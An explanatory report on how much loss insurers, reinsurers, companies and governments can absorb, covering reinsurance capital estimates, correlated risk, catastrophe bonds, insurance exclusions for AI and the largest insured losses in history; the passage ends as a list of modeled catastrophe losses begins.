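# How large a loss insurers, companies, governments and the world could pay for

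## What it means for a balance sheet to absorb a loss

Loss-absorbing capacity is the largest loss that a company, an insurer or a government can pay while still meeting its other obligations. Supervisors of banks and insurers measure it routinely, since policyholders bear part of their own losses when an insurer runs out of it. It also matters to anyone who wants the operator of a dangerous activity to pay for its risks. A court can award damages after an accident, and a legislature can require the operator to buy liability insurance or to post a bond, which is money that the operator hands over in advance and forfeits if it does harm. Each of these gives the operator a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the amount of money available to pay for them.

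Lawyers and economists call an operator judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it has assets to pay. In the standard example, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An injurer with assets y who causes harm H pays min(y, H), and the victims go without the rest. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and argued that such a company may take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that for firms with considerable assets, the limit on what they can pay matters only in large catastrophes.

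Shavell (2005) later examined two remedies, a minimum level of assets for anyone who takes up the activity and compulsory liability insurance. Both depend on the operator or an insurer having enough money to cover the loss. One of them does for most accidents, but this is in doubt for advanced artificial intelligence, even among its developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 stock-market filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of losses that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The possible payers range from reinsurers, with hundreds of billions of dollars in capital, to the world's entire population, with hundreds of trillions in net wealth (what people own minus what they owe).

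### One small balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day. If a company has assets of $100 million and liabilities of $80 million, the difference of $20 million is its capital, which accountants also call equity and insurers call surplus. Capital belongs to the shareholders, so they bear losses before the company's creditors do.

Now suppose a court orders the company to pay 30 to people it has harmed. The company then owes 110 but has only 100, so it is insolvent. The shareholders lose their 20, and the creditors, who now include the people harmed, receive 10 less than they are owed. How that shortfall is divided among them depends on how the law ranks their claims. The table treats the original 80 as debts to lenders.

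| Rank of the victims' claim | Victims receive | Lenders receive | Who bears the missing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lenders | 20 | 80 | Victims |
| Level with the lenders | 27.3 | 72.7 | Victims 2.7, lenders 7.3 |
| Ahead of the lenders | 30 | 70 | Lenders |

In American bankruptcies, injured people usually rank level with ordinary lenders and behind any lender who holds collateral, meaning assets that secure a particular debt. A company that has pledged its best assets to its banks has therefore moved its victims some way towards the first row. (The table also leaves out lawyers' fees and the value that a company loses when a liquidator breaks it up, both of which would make every row worse.)

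This company can pay everyone and survive a loss of up to 20. If the loss is larger, the victims may get more than 20, but only out of money the company owes to someone else. Its loss-absorbing capacity is therefore 20, even though it has assets of 100.

The 20 of capital is a source of funding, on the same side of the balance sheet as the debts. The company has already spent it on whatever it owns, so it could correspond to government bonds or equally to a half-built data center. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against picturing capital as cash held in reserve.

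### Stocks, flows and ready cash

Capital is a stock, an amount at one moment. Profits, insurance premiums and tax receipts are flows, amounts per year, so they can be added to capital only over a stated period. If the company in the example earns 5 a year, its shortfall of 10 is two years' profit, and creditors might agree to wait. But the accident may also end the profits, because customers leave or a regulator shuts the plant. Flows add to the capacity to pay for a loss only to the extent that they continue after it. This matters most for governments, which pay for disasters mainly out of future taxes and have comparatively little to sell.

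A company is solvent if its assets exceed its liabilities, and liquid if it can find the cash for each payment on the day it falls due. Farag and colleagues call a bank that fails the first condition "balance sheet insolvent" and one that fails the second "cash-flow insolvent". The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in its glossary IAIS (2026), defines solvency broadly enough to include liquidity. The narrower sense is more useful here because a payer can meet one condition without meeting the other.

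A shortage of cash can also destroy capital. Suppose the same company holds 5 in cash and 95 in plant, and must pay out a loss of 15 within a month. If it could sell plant at full value, it would have 85 left against debts of 80. But if buyers offer only half that value, it must sell 20 of plant to raise the 10 it lacks. It ends with 75 against debts of 80, so a loss smaller than its capital has bankrupted it. Economists call this a fire sale, which *Measuring banking resilience to adverse outcomes* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, defines as a forced, rapid sale well below fundamental value.

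Some of the money to pay for a loss exists before the event, such as a bond in a trust account or an insurer's capital. Nobody has earmarked that capital for the victims of any particular event, however. Other money comes only afterwards, when a company issues new shares, an industry pays a levy or a government borrows. Raising money afterwards is politically attractive because it costs nothing until disaster strikes, but it depends on lenders, investors and taxpayers still being able and willing to pay. An insurer's claims provisions are often much larger than its capital, but they cannot pay for a new loss because they are liabilities for events that have already happened.

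### How a loss passes from the victim to the state

The victim bears the loss first, and keeps any part of it that nobody else covers. If the law holds a company responsible, the victim has a claim on the company, and the company has a claim on its liability insurer up to the policy limit, which is the most the contract will pay. The company is responsible for anything above that limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to people with injury claims. The insurer has usually bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and recovers part of its payment from a reinsurer. The reinsurer may in turn have passed on a share, either to other reinsurers (called retrocession) or to investors who back the risk directly, for example through catastrophe bonds. The government may cover some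 of the loss too. Sometimes it has promised to pay losses above a set level, which is called a backstop, and sometimes it has promised nothing but is likely to step in. Trout expects that insurers would have to pool their capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses at all, and leaves the strictly uninsurable part to government.

Insurance of this kind would have rescued the company in the first example. With a policy limit of 15, the insurer pays 15 of the 30, and the company pays the other 15, keeps 5 of its capital and stays in business. If a reinsurer then refunds 9 to the insurer, the victims still have 30. The 9 is part of the 15, so adding the two to get 24 of insurance counts the 9 twice. The IAIS glossary uses the term "multiple gearing" for a related error inside corporate groups, where two or more companies use the same capital as a buffer at once. Across a whole economy, adding insurers'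 capital to household wealth would count most of that capital twice, because households own insurers' shares, directly or through pension funds.

### Five tests for a large number

A large balance sheet does not guarantee a large payment, so supervisors examine capital before they let an insurer count it. The ICB, the insurance regulator of the Bahamas, asks whether capital is available to absorb losses, permanent, free of fixed charges and subordinate to other claims. It asks these questions to protect an insurer's own policyholders. They need some adapting to cover other people harmed by a catastrophe, and five tests are enough for that purpose.

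Some money may be legally out of a victim's reach, because a claim runs against a particular legal entity. Shareholders normally stand to lose only their shares, and a parent company can put a hazardous business into a subsidiary that owns very little. Even a group acting in good faith may be unable to move money to the member that needs it. IAIS's *ICP 17 Capital Adequacy*, the international standard on how much capital insurers must have, tells supervisors to allow for limits on moving assets between group members. Insurance contracts exclude some losses and cap payouts on others. A state usually has to consent before anyone can sue it for damages.

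Subtracting liabilities from assets accounts for existing debts but not for other demands on the remaining capital. An insurer's surplus backs every policy it has sold, including those covering the coming year's hurricanes and car crashes, and supervisors will not let the insurer spend it down to zero on one event. The IAIS standard sets two capital thresholds. Below the higher one, the supervisor requires the insurer to raise capital or cut risk. Below the lower one, the supervisor uses its strongest powers because it no longer expects the insurer to operate effectively. Capital below these thresholds would reduce policyholders' losses in a liquidation, but an insurer cannot spend it and carry on as before.

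Whether a balance sheet can absorb a loss depends partly on whether the payer can turn its assets into cash in time. This matters more for some losses than for others. Hospitals and builders want their money within weeks, while liability lawsuits can last for years, which gives a defendant time to sell assets in an orderly way. The size of the sale matters too. One company can sell ten billion dollars of shares at close to the market price if it sells them gradually, but if every large owner tries to sell at once, there may be no buyers.

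*Does it keep its value in the event?* Wrong-way risk is the danger that a fund loses value in the same event it is meant to pay for. Suppose an AI developer posts a bond of 20 in its own shares, and the accident that triggers the bond also cuts the share price by three-quarters. The victims then receive only 5. Banks had a similar problem in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Falling house prices can reduce the value of the collateral behind a mortgage just as borrowers are defaulting, and Farag and colleagues note that banks may underestimate how many will default at the same time. Insurers' investments also rise and fall with the wider economy. This test seems the hardest of the five to pass for a civilization-scale harm (anything from the loss of a large share of world output or population to human extinction), because almost every financial asset is a claim on an economy that still works.

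*Can the payer rebuild its capital?* A company that has paid 15 out of a capital of 20 has 5 left for the next accident. After an ordinary disaster, insurers can often rebuild their capital by raising prices and attracting new investors, who see a chance to profit. Investors may stay away if they suspect that the event will recur, or that nobody understands its cause. If the payer can't rebuild its capital, the first victims still receive the same amount, but there is less for later victims if the event happens again.

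### Counting in factors of ten

Estimates of both harm and capacity are rough, and they cover such a range that ordinary subtraction gives an unhelpful answer. A better measure is the gap in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For a harm H and a capacity C, both in dollars, it is

gap = log₁₀(H/C).

The logarithm is the number of times one must multiply the capacity, C, by ten to reach the harm, H. If the accident at Shavell's nuclear plant does $10 billion of harm, and all of the utility's $100 million counts as capacity, the harm is 100 times the capacity. That is two multiplications by ten, so the gap is 2, and each dollar of harm has one cent behind it. The person with $30,000 and a liability of $100,000 has a gap of about 0.5, or 30 cents for each dollar of harm. A gap of zero means that the money exactly covers the harm, and a negative gap means that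 some money is left over.

Because the gap is logarithmic, it widens by only 0.3 if half of a payer's capital turns out to be unreachable. With a gap of 3, the victims will go largely unpaid either way, but with a gap of 0.2, the missing half could decide whether they receive most of their money or about a third. Uncertainty about the harm also affects the gap logarithmically, so a tenfold disagreement over H moves it by 1. The gap doesn't show the size of the unpaid bill, however. A harm of $10 million against a capacity of $1 million gives a gap of 1, and so does a harm of $10 trillion against $1 trillion, but the victims are short by $9 million in the first case and $9 trillion in the second.

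## Insurance and reinsurance capital

Insurers and reinsurers hold money to pay for other people's losses, so they are the obvious payers to measure first. The usual figures for reinsurers come from brokers, the firms that arrange contracts between insurers and reinsurers. Aon, one of the largest brokers, put global reinsurance capital at a record $800 billion in the middle of 2026, according to *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). About $144.5 billion of this was alternative capital, which investors put behind reinsurance contracts directly. The other $655 billion or so was traditional capital, the equity of reinsurance companies.

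A harm of $8 trillion would leave a gap of 1 against that total if reinsurers could spend the whole total on one event and their contracts covered that event. Neither condition holds for an AI catastrophe.

### Why the counts disagree

Other estimates of reinsurance capital at the end of 2025 are lower than Aon's $785 billion. The broker Gallagher Re put it at $648 billion in its *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026). The rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter put it at $663 billion, according to Reinsurance News (2026).

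Gallagher Re's and Aon's totals differ almost entirely in traditional capital. ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026) gives Gallagher Re's figures as $513 billion of traditional capital and $135 billion of alternative capital. The Griffith Insurance Education Foundation's *Beyond the Basics* (2026) gives Aon's figures for the same date as $649 billion and $136 billion. Alternative capital is fairly easy to count because investors commit it only to reinsurance. Traditional capital is harder to count because many companies sell both reinsurance and ordinary insurance from the same balance sheet, so anyone estimating the total has to decide how much of their equity to include.

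In *Q3 Global Reinsurance Trends* (2021), Aon described its figure for reinsurance capital as "a broad measure of the capital available for insurers to trade risk". AM Best counts only the equity that it attributes to reinsurance. By 2023 this was 49 percent of the total equity of the groups concerned, because reinsurers had been expanding into other kinds of insurance (AM Best, 2024).

The broker Gallagher Re also used to define reinsurance capital broadly. Its *Reinsurance Market Report* (2023) counted all the capital of any group that had at least $1 billion of capital or premiums and got at least a tenth of its premiums from reinsurance. For large groups with less reinsurance, it counted a proportional share. The total for the end of 2022 was $638 billion, of which $207 billion came from one company, Berkshire Hathaway's National Indemnity.

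Gallagher Re seems to have changed how it counts reinsurance capital in early 2026. That January it still expected a total of $838 billion for the end of 2025, including $710 billion of traditional capital, as Global Reinsurance reported. By May its figure for traditional capital had fallen to $513 billion, although reinsurers had just had an exceptionally profitable year. The $197 billion difference is about the size of National Indemnity, so Gallagher Re has probably stopped counting most or all of that company. Its growth figures fit this explanation. According to *76% of reinsurers delivered double-digit capital growth in 2025* (Wells 2026), traditional capital has risen by almost 50 percent since the end of 2022, which implies about $342 billion at that date. The old count for that date is $335 billion if National Indemnity is excluded.

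Gallagher Re's count of reinsurance capital had grown to $688 billion by mid-2026 (*Reinsurance Market Report*, half-year edition, 2026). Using this figure instead of Aon's $800 billion widens the gap for any given harm by only 0.07 orders of magnitude.

### How reinsurers lost $100 billion in 2022

Aon's series goes back to 2016 and shows that this capital can shrink quickly. The figures are in billions of dollars.

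| End of | Traditional | Alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 514 | 81 | 595 |
| 2017 | 516 | 89 | 605 |
| 2018 | 488 | 97 | 585 |
| 2019 | 530 | 95 | 625 |
| 2020 | 556 | 94 | 650 |
| 2021 | 579 | 96 | 675 |
| 2022 | 482 | 93 | 575 |
| 2023 | 562 | 108 | 670 |
| 2024 | 600 | 115 | 715 |
| 2025 | 649 | 136 | 785 |
| June 2026 | 655.5 | 144.5 | 800 |

Aon attributed the 2022 fall in reinsurers' capital to losses on their investments. Hurricane Ian struck that year and cost $52.5 billion by Aon's estimate, but most reinsurers still posted positive results (Wells, 2023, *Global reinsurer capital declined $100bn YoY in 2022*). Gallagher Re, whose total was slightly different, attributed the whole drop to lower prices for shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The companies in its main index earned $23 billion that year, but their capital still fell from $605 billion to $519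 billion.

Much of the damage came from rising interest rates, which make existing bonds less valuable. Take a reinsurer that owns a bond paying $125 million in five years and expects to pay claims of $100 million in eight. At an interest rate of 1 percent, the bond is worth about $119 million today, because that sum would grow to $125 million in five years. At 4 percent, it is worth only $103 million. If the reinsurer records the claims at their full $100 million in both cases, its capital drops from $19 million to $3 million. But at the higher rate it also needs less money today to meet those claims, since it can earn 4 percent while it waits. If the claims are discounted like the bond, they fall from $92 million to $73 million, and capital rises from $27 million to $30 million.

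Gallagher Re considers this second, "economic" way of counting more relevant, and by official measures of that kind three of the four big European reinsurers became more solvent in 2022. The economic measure seems right for a reinsurer that can keep its bonds until claims fall due, but a sudden catastrophe may force it to sell them early. If all $100 million of claims in the example came due tomorrow, the reinsurer would have to sell its bond for $103 million and would have $3 million left, the same as in its accounts. The accounting figure is therefore the better guide for a very large loss that reinsurers must pay quickly.

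The market losses of 2022 also give a rough idea of wrong-way risk, the risk that reinsurers' capital shrinks just as claims rise. No catastrophe caused those losses, but one that disrupted the wider economy could cause similar ones. Another fall of 15 percent would cut today's $800 billion of capital by about $120 billion before reinsurers paid any claims.

Aon's count of reinsurers' capital had nearly recovered by the end of 2023. New investors did little to start the recovery. Gallagher Re noted a "conspicuous absence of new capacity" in 2022, even though reinsurance prices had risen and terms had tightened. New reinsurers had entered the market in earlier periods of high prices, but AM Best saw no comparable influx this time, according to Reinsurance News. Reinsurers rebuilt their capital mainly by keeping their profits, which takes years after a large loss.

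### Adding the insurers

Reinsurers insure the primary insurers that sell policies to households and businesses. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage to property and liability for harm to others, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to official figures that Trout cites. That surplus has probably grown, because the data company Verisk reported another profitable half-year in *U.S. P/C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026).

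Adding Aon's $800 billion gives $1.9 trillion, with some double counting. National Indemnity, for example, is both an American insurer and a reinsurer, so its capital may be in both figures. So $2 trillion is a generous estimate for the two groups together. It excludes primary insurers in the rest of the world, as well as life insurers, whose capital mostly backs other kinds of promises.

### The one-in-200-year rule

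An insurer's capital has to back all its policies at once, so European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. Trout notes that, in theory, such losses should bankrupt an insurer only once in 200 years. American supervisors use a different formula with a similar purpose.

Imagine an insurer with 10,000 customers, each of whom has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in the coming year. It has promised to pay up to $10 billion in total. It expects 100 losses, costing $100 million, and collects that much in premiums (leaving aside its expenses and profit). If the customers' losses are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the number of losses is

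√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

On a bell curve, the 99.5 percent mark lies 2.58 standard deviations above the average, so the insurer will face more than about 126 losses in only one year in 200. Premiums pay for 100 of those 126 losses. The insurer needs $26 million of capital for the other 26, about a quarter of a cent for each dollar it has promised to pay.

Larger insurers need much less capital for each dollar of cover. An insurer with only 100 such customers expects one loss but must be ready for four, so it needs $3 million of capital, or three cents for each dollar of cover. In a larger pool, customers' good and bad luck is more likely to balance out, so total losses are more predictable relative to their size.

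### When one failure hits everyone

The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the losses of any two customers have a correlation of ρ, and each of n customers has a probability p of a loss, the standard deviation becomes

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

A correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses raises the standard deviation from 10 losses to 100 for the insurer with 10,000 customers. Adding customers then does little to reduce the risk per customer, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as the number of customers.

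In the extreme case, all 10,000 customers depend on the same piece of software, so either all of them suffer a loss or none do. Each customer's chance of a loss is still 1 percent and the insurer's expected cost is still $100 million, so premiums need not change. But the insurer now needs $9.9 billion of capital, nearly 400 times as much as before.

If the chance of the shared failure is 0.4 percent instead, the failure is rarer than once in 200 years, so the insurer has no losses at the 99.5 percent mark. It could hold no capital, comply with the rule as written, and go bankrupt when the software fails. Real supervisors look at more than one number and would probably object. Still, a threshold of one in 200 gives little assurance about rarer catastrophes, and none about those that nobody thought to model.

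Shared dependence of this kind already exists in AI. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision). A defect in one company's model could cause losses at many businesses at once. An insurer that had spread its policies across industries and countries might find that it had insured the same risk many times.

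### How much one event could take

Reinsurers also expect to pay large catastrophe claims every year. Verisk's models put the average annual cost of natural and other catastrophes to insurers at $171 billion worldwide, about two-thirds of it in the United States. Many reinsurers publish a catastrophe budget, the amount they expect to pay for natural disasters in a normal year. They build this amount into their prices, so losses within budget don't reduce their capital. Losses have stayed within budget for the last three years, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, although insured losses from natural catastrophes passed $100 billion worldwide for the sixth year in a row in 2025. But budgets can be too low. Gallagher Re found that reinsurers' average losses from 2018 to 2022 exceeded what they had budgeted for 2022.

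An AI catastrophe would add to these claims, and the amount available to pay for it depends on how much damage reinsurers could accept to their own business. Michael van Wegen of Gallagher Re estimated that the industry could absorb an extra insured loss of $50–75 billion in 2026 and still earn the return its shareholders require, according to Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1’26 to record $147bn* (2026). Reinsurers could pay for a loss of this size mostly out of profit.

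Beyond that, they would have to use spare capital. AM Best estimated that traditional reinsurers were using 77 percent of their available capital at the end of 2025 (Asia Insurance Review, *Reinsurance capital to hit new record US$705bn later this year*, 2026). AM Best counts $540 billion of capital, which would leave about $125 billion unused.

Supervisors would let reinsurers lose even more. In mid-2025 the top four European reinsurers had, on average, 268 percent of the capital they were required to hold, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Global reinsurance dedicated capital increases 5% to $805 billion in H12025* (2025). If the whole industry were equally strong, it could lose about $500 billion of its $800 billion and still meet the requirement. The true figure is surely lower, because those four companies are among the strongest. They also aim to stay far above the minimum, because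 insurers don't want to buy protection from a reinsurer that might fail. Even if the industry still met the requirement after losing $500 billion, it would have trouble selling its usual cover for the next hurricane season.

Reinsurers could therefore pay somewhere between $125 billion and $500 billion for a single event without going out of business, and the lower end seems more realistic. Primary insurers would add to this from their own surplus, subject to similar limits.

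### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid the problem of one pool of capital backing many promises. An insurer that wants $100 million of protection against Florida hurricanes, for example, arranges for a separate company to sell $100 million of bonds to investors. The company puts the proceeds into safe assets such as Treasury bills. The insurer pays the company a premium, which the company passes on to the investors along with the interest on those assets. If no hurricane of the agreed kind strikes before the bonds mature, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the insurer gets some or all of the money.

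Every dollar of cover thus has a full dollar behind it, compared with a quarter of a cent in the example of the 10,000 independent customers. The industry calls this full collateralization. The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, and Treasury bills are easy to sell and usually keep their value in a crisis. The bond is therefore one of the most reliable sources of money for the event it covers.

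The bond pays nothing for any other event, and once the collateral is gone the investors owe nothing more. Artemis put the catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of June 2026 at a record $65.6 billion. That total is divided among many separate bonds, mostly covering natural disasters in particular places, and the collateral for one cannot cover losses under another.

Investors have recently begun to put money into liability insurance, where claims can take years to settle, and Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as one way of covering the largest AI losses. Existing catastrophe bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. Aon expects these uncorrelated returns to keep drawing investors in, according to the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation. But a serious AI accident might well bring down share prices, including those of AI companies.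 Investors would then lose money on their bonds and shares together, and would want a higher return for taking that risk.

### Limits are promises

An insurer's policy limits add up to far more than its capital. In the example, $26 million of capital supports $10 billion of policy limits. Trout estimates the limits of all American property and casualty policies at $30–45 trillion. The estimate divides American insurers' annual premiums, about $0.9 trillion, by an assumed average premium of 2 to 3 percent of the cover it buys.

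The result depends on that assumed rate, and actual rates vary widely by type of insurance. An average of 8 percent would lower the total to about $11 trillion. Trout also doubts that total limits are more than about ten times the industry's $1.1 trillion surplus, but the $30–45 trillion estimate is 27 to 41 times the surplus. Under either estimate, the limits don't measure how much loss insurers could absorb. If every policyholder made a maximum claim in the same year, insurers would run out of money after paying a few cents on the dollar, or perhaps ten cents under the lower estimate.

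For the victims of a single company, that company's policy limits matter more than the insurance industry's capital. The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, and Trout concludes that the most coverage anyone has assembled is in the low tens of billions and "certainly no greater than $20 billion".

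That ceiling is a judgment based on existing policies, which reflect how much cover companies wanted as well as how much insurers would sell, so a determined buyer might get somewhat more. Recent deals are well below the ceiling, even for some of the most expensive private facilities in the world. Aon (2026) announced in July that it had expanded its insurance program for the construction and operation of data centers to $5 billion.

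The ceiling is better explained by insurers' need to spread their risks than by a shortage of capital. No insurer wants to stake a large part of its capital on one customer, because a single loss could then ruin it. Capital is so plentiful that reinsurers have been cutting their prices. Gallagher Re's index of property catastrophe rates fell by 15 percent at the January 2026 renewals (Dyson, 2026). The $20 billion ceiling is 2.5 percent of global reinsurance capital. If one AI developer caused $1 trillion of harm, the gap would be about 0.1 orders of magnitude measured against all reinsurance capital, but 1.7 measured against the most cover that the developer could have bought.

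### Can AI losses reach this money?

Ordinary business policies may already pay for some accidents involving AI. Trout describes three kinds. Professional liability insurance for technology companies might pay if a carelessly built agent gives a customer false information or makes a trade it shouldn't have. General liability insurance might pay if an AI system inside a physical product injures someone. Some cyber policies might cover a developer whose agent creates a security hole. Few of these contracts mention AI, and insurers call this "silent" cover. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. Insurance brokers therefore generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots or breaches of copyright.

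For large catastrophes, Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Such events are among the most plausible ways for an AI system to cause losses in the hundreds of billions. If hackers used an AI system to shut down a power grid for a month, insurers could cite the infrastructure exclusion, and also the war exclusion if the hackers worked for a foreign government. Policyholders would sue and might sometimes win, but they would wait a long time for the money.

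Limits on individual claims further reduce the available sum. A policy usually has one limit on total payments in a year and a lower limit on all losses from the same mistake. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a data breach affects 100,000 of its customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as one occurrence and pays at most $5 million, or $50 per customer. The per-claim limit would also apply to an AI accident that harmed millions of people through a single fault, no matter how large the policy's overall limit was.

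Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. In November 2025 an insurance agents' association reported that Verisk, which models catastrophes and drafts standard policy wordings, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Because generative AI includes systems that produce text, images or code, a broad exclusion could remove most of the leading developers' current products from such a policy. Trout and colleagues say these exclusions may be necessary, because insurers had been covering AI risks without charging for them, but also that the exclusions widen the gap in cover for businesses. As of July 2026, silent cover still made up most of insurers' exposure to AI.

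Insurers may be underestimating that exposure. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If large claims arrive under silent cover, insurers will have to pay them from capital set aside for other things. This would help the victims of the first such accident, but it would probably also lead insurers to exclude AI more thoroughly before the next one.

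Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Trout and colleagues describe this market as early and inconsistent. They think a business could assemble billions in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on matters such as incident data and safety standards, which implies that nobody can buy that much today. Trout and several of these colleagues work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market, so the date may be optimistic. Insurers normally start with small limits and raise them as they gather data on past claims. With AI, that data goes out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. Claims from two years ago are a poor guide to systems that can do far more.

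Even these advocates of AI insurance advise insurers to exclude, for now, accumulation risks that nobody can yet insure, such as the failure of a company that supplies AI models to other businesses. They propose new institutions, with governments covering part of the loss, for chemical, biological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over an AI system. An insurer that follows this advice protects its capital from a failure that could hit all its customers at once, but leaves that risk with the customers.

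## The largest losses insurers have paid

Insurers have never had to pay out close to all their capital. Their largest loss from a single event was Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and cost them $105 billion in 2024 prices, according to Swiss Re's *Hurricane Katrina*. Swiss Re is one of the largest reinsurers, and its catastrophe records go back to 1970.

### The costliest events

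A dollar bought more than twice as much in 1992 as in 2025, so without adjusting for inflation, older losses look too small next to recent ones. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) adjusts old losses using the US consumer price index. The table does the same for ten large events, starting from Swiss Re's estimates where possible. Figures are approximate and in billions of dollars.

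| Event | Insured loss at the time | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 65 | 108 |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | 50–65 | 55–72 |
| Japan earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | 35 | 50 |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 32 | 42 |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | 30 | 42 |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | 40 | 40 |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | 30 | 39 |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | 30 | 39 |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | 16 | 36 |
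| September 11 attacks, 2001 (property only) | 19 | 35 |

Adjusting the losses for inflation moves the Los Angeles fires from third place to sixth and Andrew above September 11. Katrina stays first by a wide margin. The lower places are less certain because estimates differ and several losses are within a few billion dollars of one another. Claims Journal (2023) gives a wide range for Ian, and Market Realist's *A Closer Look at the Costliest Catastrophes* (2015) puts the Japanese loss at $40 billion, or about $57 billion today. Hurricane Ida in 2021 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 are also among these closely ranked events.

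Adjusting for consumer prices also leaves out changes in population and property. Far more people now live in south Florida than in 1992, in more expensive houses. Swiss Re's *Hurricanes and earthquakes could lead to global insured losses* (2025) estimates that a hurricane on the path of Andrew, ninth in the table, would now cost insurers about $100 billion, nearly three times Andrew's inflation-adjusted loss. Swiss Re expects a repeat of Katrina, first in the table, to cost roughly the same, since New Orleans has better flood defenses and fewer people than it had in 2005.

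For loss-absorbing capacity, it is more useful to compare each loss with the capital available when it happened. American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of about $160 billion in 1992 and about $400 billion just before Katrina, so Andrew equaled a tenth of their surplus and Katrina about a sixth. The Los Angeles fires equaled less than 4 percent of the $1.1 trillion surplus of 2023. (Foreign insurers and reinsurers paid part of all three losses, so the true burden on American insurers was smaller.)

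### What counts as one event

The September 11 figure is low because Swiss Re's data leave out liability and life insurance. With those and injured workers' claims included, the attacks cost insurers about $32 billion at the time, or $58 billion in 2025 prices, roughly the same as Hurricane Ian. Swiss Re warns that leaving out liability tends to understate the cost of man-made disasters, and its data also exclude war. An AI accident might produce mostly liability claims, in which case Swiss Re's ranking of insured losses, the best known, would leave out much of the loss.

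The attacks also led to a long dispute over whether they were one insured occurrence or two. Larry Silverstein's company had leased the World Trade Center a few weeks earlier and had about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence. It argued that the two plane strikes were separate occurrences and claimed twice that sum. In 2004 juries decided that the attacks were one occurrence under some insurers' wording and could be two under others'. The parties settled in 2007 for a total of about $4.6 billion.

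The Los Angeles figure also combines two fires, Palisades and Eaton, which burned in the same windstorm. They cost insurers roughly $23 billion and $18 billion, so neither would be large enough to appear in the table on its own.

### The costliest years

Insurers can pay far more over a year than for its largest single event. The most expensive year of the past decade was 2017, when they paid $144 billion. Intelligent Insurer (2018) attributes $92 billion of that to Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and another $14 billion to wildfires. By 2022, Swiss Re's figure for 2017 had risen to $173 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Hurricane Ian sees global insurance sector suffer more than $100bn loss*. Inflation seems to explain the increase, and in 2025 prices the figure would be about $190 billion.

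Insured losses from natural catastrophes came to $141 billion in 2024 and $107 billion in 2025, both in 2025 prices. No hurricane struck the United States in 2025, so without the Los Angeles fires that year's total would have been the lowest since 2016. The long-term trend implies losses of $140 billion for 2025 and $148 billion for 2026.

Swiss Re calls a year a peak year if losses exceed the trend by at least one standard deviation. It counts five between 1995 and 2024 (1999, 2004, 2005, 2011 and 2017). Urs Baertschi, who runs its property and casualty reinsurance business, said in March 2026 that losses in such a year could "exceed USD 300 billion", according to PreventionWeb's *Wildfires, storms, floods contribute to record 92% of global insured losses*. Swiss Re estimates a 10 percent chance that losses will reach $320 billion in 2026.

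If insurers paid $320 billion in one year, it would be well above anything they have paid before, but the total could come from several hurricanes and an earthquake, each affecting different insurers. A single AI failure that cost insurers $320 billion would be three times as large a loss as Hurricane Katrina.

### What the models expect

Insurers have only a few decades of good loss data, too little to show how bad a rare year could be, so they rely on catastrophe models, which simulate many possible versions of a single year. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) draws on a catalog of 100,000 simulated years. For each year, the model generates storms, earthquakes and fires, estimates the damage to insured buildings and adds up the claims. The average annual loss across all the simulated years is $171 billion.

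Modelers estimate extreme losses by ranking the same totals from largest to smallest. In a catalog of 100,000 years, the 1,000th largest total is the amount that insurers' losses have a 1 percent chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. They call this the 100-year loss, or the loss with a return period of 100 years. The name is misleading because such a loss can occur in two consecutive years, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). Verisk's worldwide estimates are as follows.

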